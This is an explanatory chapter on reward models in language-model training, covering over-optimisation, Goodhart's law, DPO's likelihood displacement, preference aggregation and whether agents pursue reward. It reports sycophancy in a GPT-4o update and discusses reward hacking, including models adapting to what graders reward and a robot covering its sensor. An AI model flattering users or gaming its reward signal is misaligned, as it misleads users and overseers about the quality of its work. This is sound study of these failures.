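Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of the reward model's scores over answers that the current policy tends to write. They prove that the time needed to raise either the reward model's score or the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation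 should reduce the effect, because it enlarges small differences, but the theorem concerns the plain objective.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a separate high-quality reward model to provide the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows how each property correlated with the gains after one pass over the training prompts.

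| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own score | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With so few reward models, they are strongly influenced by the sixth, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Variance and accuracy together predicted true reward best.

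For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a lower variance. With longer training, this advantage disappeared. The true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could then fall. With more accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from its starting point.

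Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a benchmark. In their test, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, and most of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. Accuracy on the test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N sampling. It was also a useful signal for PPO, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models, so choosing the highest-scoring reward model can be a mistake.

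Part of the benchmark tests the size of score differences as well as their order. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" may still put both above every wrong answer, but a policy trained on it will learn to answer "red" every time. Malik and colleagues therefore check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

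### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers quality by the true standard. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the reward model is an imperfect measure of quality.

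Researchers usually study this by using a trusted reward model in place of people. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models on the judgements of such a "gold-standard" model, then optimised language models against the proxies. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the gold-standard model's score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The fall was less steep with larger reward models and more training data.

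Bai and colleagues, also in 2022, split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second to check its progress. According to Lambert, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can catch quirks of one reward model, but not faults that both halves of the data share. If people in both halves chose longer answers regardless of quality, both scores would keep rising as the answers got longer.

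An April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic is probably an example of a shared fault. When a user claimed to be "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert explains that preference data can encourage such behaviour if it gives too much weight to sounding supportive. A policy trained with a reward model that predicts those preferences perfectly could still be bad for its users.

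Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues' results suggest that imperfect rewards don't always lead to over-optimisation, although Lambert calls it unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. The researchers generated small simulated tasks, such as grids to cross and trees of choices, and optimised proxy rewards at varying distances from the true one. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They drew the rewards at random, so we can't infer from this figure how often over-optimisation happens with language models.

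### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, a list of numbers called its occupancy measure. The return is a weighted sum of these numbers. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the policies that never choose at random are at its corners.

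For the cleaning robot, this shape is a triangle. Each run ends with the robot sweeping the hall, sweeping the kitchen or switching off, so the shares of these three outcomes fully describe the policy. The return is 1 × the hall's share + 4 × the kitchen's share. Suppose that for the owner with guests coming, a swept hall is really worth 4, a swept kitchen 2 and an idle robot 0.

Training starts with the coin-flipping policy and follows the direction in which the points rise fastest. This path crosses the triangle until it reaches a side, then follows that side to a corner.

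| Stage | Sweeps hall | Sweeps kitchen | Switches off | Points | Worth to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Reaches the side | 44% | 56% | 0% | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Reaches the corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Switching off loses points and is also bad for the owner, so at first both measures improve. Once the robot never switches off, it can earn more points only by sweeping the kitchen instead of the hall, which the owner doesn't want. The boundary forces the path to turn, and after a turn the true return can start to fall. It doesn't always fall, which is why many proxies cause no harm.

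The angle between two rewards, measured within this shape, shows how much they disagree. At 0 degrees, they rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, a path that starts inside the shape improves both rewards at first. In the example, the angle is 66 degrees.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path has turned by an angle φ away from the proxy's direction, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward could be falling. The rate at which the proxy return rises, per unit of distance the policy moves, is proportional to cos φ, so the developer can monitor that rate and stop as soon as it drops below sin θ times its maximum.

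When θ is 66 degrees, the threshold is 91 per cent of the maximum rate. Along the side of the triangle, the points rise at only 60 per cent of the maximum rate, so the robot stops when it reaches the side and the owner gets 2.89 instead of 2. But if the points had matched the owner's wishes, stopping there would have given the owner 2.67 instead of 4. The rule lets training continue along the side only if the owner can be sure that θ is less than 37 degrees.

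In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true return, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the task. The simulations supplied the correct angle, which a developer working with real people would have to estimate.

The team's blog post on the work, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew several objections. John Wentworth argued that the law is about generalisation rather than approximation, since a proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to optimise. The standard cases involve proxies that stop working in new circumstances, as when a bounty on dead snakes, meant to reduce their number, led people to farm them. One of the team replied that the angle weights all states and actions equally, so two rewards that agree only on familiar behaviour can be far apart by this measure. Equal weighting answers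 the objection in theory, but it makes the angle hard to estimate from ordinary data, which covers mostly familiar behaviour.

Another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through this shape. The geometry shows how a flawed reward can help at first and harm later, but developers of language models can't yet use it to decide when to stop training.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

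The examples so far have assumed that people's choices reflect the reward in what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this is usually wrong for behaviour over several steps. The standard method adds up the rewards in each clip of behaviour and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. The alternative assumption is that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible decisions.

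Suppose people compare two one-step clips of the cleaning robot under the original points. In one it sweeps the hall for 1 point, and in the other it drives to the kitchen for none. If people choose by summed reward, they should pick the sweeping clip 73 per cent of the time. But driving to the kitchen leads to 4 points, so driving has no regret, while sweeping the hall has a regret of 3 points. If people choose by regret, they should pick the driving clip 95 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues report earlier work in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did.

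If people judge by regret but the developer assumes summed reward, the fitted scores are advantages under the best policy, not rewards: 0 for driving, −3 for sweeping the hall, 0 for sweeping the kitchen and −4 for switching off there. Treating them as rewards does little harm, because the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The highest total still comes from driving and then sweeping the kitchen.

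The problem is that the loss doesn't determine the constant added to every step's score. When all the clips in the data have the same length, subtracting 4 from every step's score doesn't change the loss. But sweeping the hall now totals −7 in one step, while driving and sweeping the kitchen totals −8 in two, so the robot stays in the hall. A large positive constant would have the opposite effect in tasks where the agent can keep going, because the agent would earn more by never finishing.

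One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, this greatly improved the policies learned by treating the scores as rewards. A simpler method is to take the action with the highest score in each state, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action that is. However, the simulated preferences in these tests followed the regret model exactly, and Knox and colleagues accept that real preferences don't always do so.

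For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two theories give the same result, because the answers being compared start from the same prompt and end the task. The theories differ in conversations, where developers usually train each reply as if nothing followed it. That is hard to justify if the score is only the reward for that reply. If people judge by regret, the score already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. This would help to explain why the usual method works, but the explanation assumes that people correctly foresee where a reply will lead.

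### When people want different things

Fitting a single reward model also means assuming that everyone would give the same scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if the Bradley-Terry model fits each person, it may not fit the whole population. If it doesn't, the reward model can't match people's choices, however much data it has.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this hurts the average user. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with those utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

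Suppose 19 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B. The other 81 per cent get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B. How often people choose the answer they prefer depends on a sharpness parameter s, which multiplies the difference in utility in the Bradley-Terry formula. With s = 5, the first group chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time and the second group chooses it 37.8 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins 49.5 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model gives B the higher score, although A's average utility is more than twice B's.

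Strong feelings count for too little because a person can't choose A more than 100 per cent of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 when s is 5 and about 5 when s is 10.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do much worse than this limit when a KL constraint keeps the policy close to a reference model. The example again uses three answers and s = 5.

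| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C. A wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons with C, and B wins 3.6 per cent because of the small group's strong preference, so the reward model scores B above A. In a direct comparison, people would choose A over B 71 per cent of the time. The wrong ranking does no harm if the policy can write C, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the constraint leaves only A and B, and training favours B. Users then get an average of 0.03 when they could have had 0.194, about 6.5 times as much.

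Gölz and colleagues show that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with s, and that it can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently. In their analysis, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, has the same distortion.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy the constraint allows. It doesn't give each answer a score. In the three-answer example, it would choose A over B because it uses the direct comparison between them. Its distortion never exceeds the limit above, whatever the reference model or the mix of comparisons.

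These are worst cases, and the theory doesn't show how often real training comes close to them. It also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Someone who thinks each user should have one vote might accept B in the two-answer example. But the three-answer example is a failure by that standard too, since most people would choose A over B.

### Can a better optimiser serve people worse?

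The two-answer example shows that closing the gap between loss and reward can widen the gap between reward and preferences. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and the reward model has unlimited data, so it predicts the overall choices perfectly. B's score is then 0.022 higher than A's. The table shows the best policy for different strengths of the KL penalty.

| Penalty weight, β | Share of B | Average utility to users |
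|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.136 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.130 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.081 |

Each row has a higher reward and a lower average utility than the row above it. An algorithm that increased the reward only slightly would therefore leave users better off than one that maximized it.

The experiments give the argument only partial support. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. This faster progress didn't lead to a higher true reward than the other reward models achieved. But their perfectly accurate reward model with low variance did poorly because the policy learned from it so slowly, and a more effective optimiser would have helped in that case.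 In most of Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, too, harder optimisation never made the true return fall.

Whether a better optimiser helps depends on how good the reward model is and how far training goes. A better optimiser reaches good behaviour sooner while the reward model's score and the true reward are both rising, but once the true reward has peaked, it also makes the true reward fall faster. A developer who fixes a fault in the training software may therefore find that a previously safe run length now goes past the peak.

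It also matters whether the optimiser applies the KL penalty, which is part of the objective. In the example of the odd answer, a perfect optimiser with β = 2 writes that answer only 1.5 per cent of the time, but one that raised the reward without applying the penalty would end up writing it almost every time. As the previous section explained, some common ways of coding the penalty give the wrong gradient. Correcting them narrows the first gap and protects against the second.

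A weak optimiser is not a dependable safeguard either. The reference model writes the odd answer only once in 10,000 attempts, so a weak optimiser may miss it for a long time, but a large training run generates far more answers than that. Noisy or biased updates can also make the policy worse by both standards, as in the runs that collapsed because of rounding differences. Developers have a better chance of stopping near the peak if they deliberately limit how far the policy moves and regularly ask people to compare its latest answers with earlier ones.

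## Does training directly on preference pairs close the gap?

Training directly on preference pairs removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it doesn't close the gap between a loss and its objective. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same best policy as fitting a reward model and then training against it with a KL penalty, but only under three conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. The DPO loss can fall almost to zero while the model becomes less likely to write the answers people preferred.

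### From a reward model to a loss on the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, which the previous section derived. It gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Computing Z for a language model is impractical because there are too many possible answers. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

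r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so Z cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = log(1 + e^(−βm))

m = log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

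The margin m is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to the rejected answer's since training began. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. We can compute the gradient of this loss by ordinary backpropagation on a fixed set of pairs, without generating any text.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 75 per cent of comparisons, and the reference model writes both equally often. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when βm = log 3, so the trained model's odds of writing A over B are 3^(1/β). That is 3 to 1 when β is 1 and 9 to 1 when β is 0.5. A perfect reward model followed by perfect KL-penalised training would give the same odds.

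The first condition for this equivalence is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, DPO makes the same kind of error as a reward model.

The second condition is that the data cover every answer the policy might write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where the data compare only the first two and each wins once. If the reference model writes the three answers 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time, any policy that keeps the first two equally likely minimises the loss. A policy that writes them 0.5, 0.5 and 99 per cent of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference model, 0.693.

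A reward model fitted to these comparisons would also have to extrapolate the third answer's score. But reinforcement learning would then generate the third answer and apply the KL penalty to it. That penalty is 3.8β for this policy. The DPO loss has no penalty for moving probability to answers outside the data.

The third condition is that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, and the loss for a single judgement has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that one person's choice is not evidence that everybody would choose the same way, but training on that pair pushes the model towards predicting that they would.

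### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on the margin, so very different changes to the policy can produce the same loss. In the table, β is 0.1.

| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Loss | The preferred answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | No more or less likely |
| +5 | −25 | 0.049 | 148 times more likely |
| 0 | −30 | 0.049 | No more or less likely |
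| −10 | −40 | 0.049 | About 22,000 times less likely |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens, a fall of 10 makes each token about 5 per cent less likely on average. The model may be writing the same content in other words, so whether the fall is harmful depends on which answers have become more likely.

DPO's gradient is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer's, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. If each answer had its own parameters, every step would make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. But in a neural network the two answers share parameters, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the preferred answer's.

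### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make a third, wrong answer more likely. Suppose one number inside a model controls how negative its reply is. Raising it by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Never", adds 1 to the score of "No" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Yes". The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If a developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", training can do this only by lowering the number, which also makes "Yes" more likely.

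| Amount by which the number falls | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 65% | 5% | 30% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 23% | 1% | 77% | 0.598 |

Razin and colleagues prove that something similar happens in real models, which represent each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding, if training can adjust the model's internal representations directly. The preferred token tends to lose more probability when its embedding is similar to the rejected token's. The tokens that gain the most have embeddings that point in the direction of the difference between those two embeddings.

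The experiment used the simplest possible training data. Each run trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, which gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
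|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The change in the third row is harmless because the model switched to another spelling of the same word. The other three rows include tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many examples or tokens, or to the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. None of these is necessary for displacement, since it occurred with one example and one token, including in models that had skipped supervised training.

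In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, two models that already refused most harmful requests each wrote two full answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The researchers labelled refusals as preferred and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or both complied. Although refusals were preferred, training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

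In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training made one refusal less likely, but the other also became less likely, and compliance became more likely. The developers' wishes were clear and the loss fell as intended, so the failure was a mismatch between the loss and the objective.

When models were trained on separate sets of 512 pairs, the preferred answers' probability always fell more on the sets where the model's internal representations of the two answers were more similar. Counting the differences in wording between the answers didn't predict the fall. Training on the least similar 5 per cent of the safety pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This held for selections of up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but larger selections brought the problem back.

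Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply. Yet models trained with DPO often do well on general instruction-following tests, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting.

We should also expect training to make the preferred answers somewhat less likely. Developers usually train the reference model on those answers first, so they resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference model is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. For example, if the reference model writes two answers equally often and the new policy writes them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the average is 0.5 × log 1.8 + 0.5 × log 0.2 = −0.51. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the preferred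 answers became less likely, and got worse only after a certain point.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how a DPO step changes an answer's probability. The step raises the probability if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the current implicit reward predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. An answer that people usually prefer can therefore lose probability if the model already overestimates how often it wins.

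### Do trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which is the least one might expect from training on pairs. They measured it for four publicly available models, two trained with DPO and two with other preference methods, and calculated what perfect optimisation would have achieved. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

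| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first column is below 50 per cent partly because preferred answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces this effect, but the models still do little better than chance.

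The margin measures improvement over the reference model, so a policy can have a good margin and still rank the pair wrongly. Let c be how far the rejected answer's log-probability exceeds the preferred one's under the reference model. The ranking becomes correct only when m reaches c, so the loss must fall to log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 when c is 10 and 0.007 when c is 50. At the loss of 0.049 in the earlier example, a pair with c = 50 would still be ranked wrongly.

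Chen and colleagues trained three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. In the run they describe in detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly. Further training corrected more pairs, but only well after the model had begun to overfit.

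They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and their results show why. They also measured the win rate, which is how often a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's answer to another one. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, the win rate declined even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. A model can therefore learn to tell good answers from bad ones without writing good ones. The low ranking accuracies still show that trained models end up far from the optimum at which DPO matches reinforcement learning.

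### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO leads to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

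For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a small β, which allows larger changes, the best results came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Adding a length penalty changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so the problem was not only long summaries.

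A developer could not have identified the best model from the loss. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had little relation to either the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

These results come mainly from one task, with an AI judge and models that are small by current standards. The researchers saw similar trends with a Gemma model and with conversational data. They also tested their explanation in a small artificial task with a tree of action sequences and a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The loss doesn't prevent this, as in the example with three answers.

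### Other ways to score a pair

The number of wrongly ordered pairs, like a classifier's error rate, has no useful derivative, so DPO, IPO and SLiC each replace it with a different surrogate. If z stands for βm, the versions in these experiments are:

| | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | log(1 + e^(−z)) | (z − 1)² | max(0, 1 − z) |
| Loss at z = 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss at z = 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
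| Loss at z = 3 | 0.049 | 4 | 0 |
| Best z if 75% of people prefer the answer | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best z if everyone prefers it | No limit | 1 | 1 |

DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches its target, and IPO's loss rises again if the margin goes past its target. SLiC's best margin is the same for a 75 per cent majority as for a unanimous one. IPO's best margin depends on the size of the majority, but IPO corresponds to a model in which the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in reward, which is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

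IPO's target for the margin limits how far the two probabilities can move apart, but it doesn't prevent displacement. With β = 0.1, the loss is zero if the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 20. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (ICML 2025), Agarwal, Dann and Marinov prove that a policy with a nearly minimal loss is close to a good benchmark policy if three conditions hold: training can reach the benchmark policy, the data cover the answers the benchmark would write, and the loss stays curved near its minimum. Curvature matters because a small excess in a nearly flat loss can hide a large error in the policy. For example, with β = 0.1, raising DPO's z from 3 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.05 but increases the gap in log-probability from 30 to 100.

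They then trained a summarising model with 770 million parameters and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the initial model. Both losses improved the summaries at first. With DPO's loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, and the average margin ended at about 73. With IPO's squared loss, quality stayed high and the margin ended at about 5. The curvature of the loss at those margins was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO. The probabilities of preferred answers fell under both losses, but much more sharply under DPO's.

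Some methods also leave out the reference model. SimPO, for example, compares the answers' average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed amount. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, dropping the reference model made IPO's squared loss perform slightly but consistently worse. The comparison was less clear with DPO's loss, because the version without a reference model did better early on and both versions later collapsed. The tests covered only one model on one task, but the IPO result agrees with that of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues.

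### Does GRPO have the same problem?

GRPO also makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it generates new answers throughout training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, presented at ICML). For each maths problem, they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. They restored the original model before the next problem.

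With GRPO training, the probability of right answers rose very little on many problems and fell on some. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the updates that lower the probability of wrong answers, the probability of right answers usually rose much more, often several times as much. GRPO's smallest gains came on problems where a wrong answer was nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in such an answer, including the correct steps it shares with right answers.

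Removing the negative updates altogether lowered average performance by 1.3 per cent in a full training run. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that most lowered the probability of right answers, and report consistent gains on maths tests for models of up to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that wrong answers do more damage when they resemble right ones or when the model had given them a low probability.

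With fresh answers, large groups and small steps, GRPO's average update on a problem raises the success rate, even if some of the sampled right answers become less likely. If probability moves to wrong answers, the model will write more of them in the next batch and the checker will mark them wrong, a correction that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks.

### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset?

The case for direct methods is mainly practical. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert says their greatest effect has been to let more people experiment with preference training. Direct methods need no reward model, value network or text generation during training, so a developer can quickly compare datasets and settings. The developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO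 on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later comparisons mostly favour reinforcement learning. Lambert cites three studies from 2024, two that compared algorithms on controlled data and one that examined the role of fresh answers. He says DPO and its variants performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in all three. He thinks the biggest reason is probably that DPO trains on fixed data, and that displacement may also contribute. But he considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, so a small disadvantage may be worth accepting for a simpler method.

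Developers can address displacement without generating new answers:

- They can remove pairs whose answers are too similar, as Razin and colleagues did.
- They can add a supervised term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. With a weight of 0.1, a fall of 10 in its log-probability would add 1 to the loss, more than the 0.644 that DPO gains in the earlier example. In the safety experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.
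- They can change the loss. Lambert names Cal-DPO, which adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the implicit reward.

The alternative is to generate new answers during training and have them judged, as in a variant called Online DPO. In the "No" and "Never" example, "Yes" would appear in 30 per cent of answers after the first step, and a judge would rate it worse than "No". Sampling answers only once, at the start, is not enough. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, but nobody collected new ones as the models changed.

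New answers also need new judgements, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them throughout a long training run, so developers usually use a reward model or another language model as the judge. This helps close the gap between loss and reward, but it brings back the learned judge that DPO was designed to avoid, along with the risk that the policy will exploit the judge's mistakes.

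## Does an agent trained on reward come to pursue reward?

An agent trained on reward may come to pursue reward, but the mathematics of policy gradients doesn't guarantee it. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, and many different aims could have produced the same behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some language models adapt to what they believe a grader rewards, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. We can't tell from these experiments whether the models value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

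### Obtaining reward and pursuing it

Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Training selects for high reward, because its updates tend to raise the expected return J.
- The trained policy obtains high reward, which developers can check by running it.
- The trained policy pursues reward, and would give up the task to get it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so it can apply to an agent with no internal representation of reward.

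Suppose the cleaning robot's points for the kitchen come from a dirt sensor, and the robot has learned to earn 4 points per run by sweeping there. To apply Turner's test, the owner would have to offer the robot a choice between covering the sensor, which earns the points but leaves the floor dirty, and sweeping with the sensor unplugged. If this choice never came up in training, a robot that aims for a clean floor and one that aims for a clean sensor reading could have the same loss and the same return.

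The word "loss" causes similar confusion. Turner distinguishes four uses of it:

| Use of "loss" | Example with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Numbers computed during training | The values that the software calculates from each batch of runs |
| A mathematical function | The formula that theorems about the training describe |
| A representation of a goal | The idea that the loss stands for "keep the kitchen clean" |
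| Something an agent wants to minimise | A possible motive of the trained robot |

Turner would use the word "loss" only for the computed numbers and the mathematical function. He objects to calling a loss "aligned" with a goal, because this doesn't explain how the trained agent will think or act. Saying that an agent wants to minimise loss is also ambiguous. It might want a low number in the computer's memory or want to make perfect predictions, and these aims would lead to very different behaviour.

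Designers can still usefully ask whether behaviour they dislike would get a high loss. If it would, training tends to correct it, but only if the behaviour occurs during training.

### What follows from the mathematics

In a policy-gradient update, reward only scales the change each recorded action makes to the policy, and the sampled gradient includes only actions the policy took. The policy also need not receive reward as an input, so a language model can complete its training without a score ever appearing in its input. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping the policy than as a goal given to it.

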